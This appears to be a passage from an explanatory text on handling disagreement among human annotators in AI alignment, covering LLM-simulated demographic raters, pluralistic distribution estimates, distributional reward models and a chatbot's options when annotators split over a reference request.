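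Using a language model in place of the jurors would be cheaper, but it may not represent them accurately. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports a test in which models were told to rate text as a member of a particular group would. For politeness, only 5 of 11 demographic profiles shifted the models' ratings in the direction that the group's real ratings differed from the average. The instructions tended to shift ratings the same way whatever the group. An engineer who told a model to "answer as a philosopher" could get a stereotype of philosophers, and would need real philosophers' judgements to check.

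The last method keeps the full distribution of labels. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates such distributions without collecting new labels, by having a language model generate several perspectives within each demographic group. This allows for disagreement inside groups, which earlier methods overlooked, and the estimates were 8% to 26% closer to real survey answers than those of an earlier method. Weighting every group equally worked better than weighting groups by size, partly because the estimates were worse for the larger groups. That is a good technical reason for equal weights, but equal weights also give small groups more influence, so the choice of weights affects both accuracy and fairness.

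Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of one. A developer can use these to detect disagreement even when nobody recorded who the annotators were, and to avoid responses that some people strongly dislike. Suppose response A scores 4 with philosophers and −2 with engineers, while response B scores 0.5 with both. In an evenly mixed pool, A has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, but a cautious developer could choose B because its lowest score is better. This protects a minority from answers it finds unacceptable, though it may also favour bland answers that nobody objects to or finds very useful.

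Keeping the distribution of annotators' judgements leaves open what the chatbot should do. If 45% of annotators prefer that it decline to hide the dismissal, it could decline 45% of the time, but then two users with the same request would get different treatment by chance. It could always write the reference without mentioning the dismissal, which would again follow the majority. Or it could explain the disagreement and let the user decide, but then the employer who will rely on the reference would have no influence on the decision.
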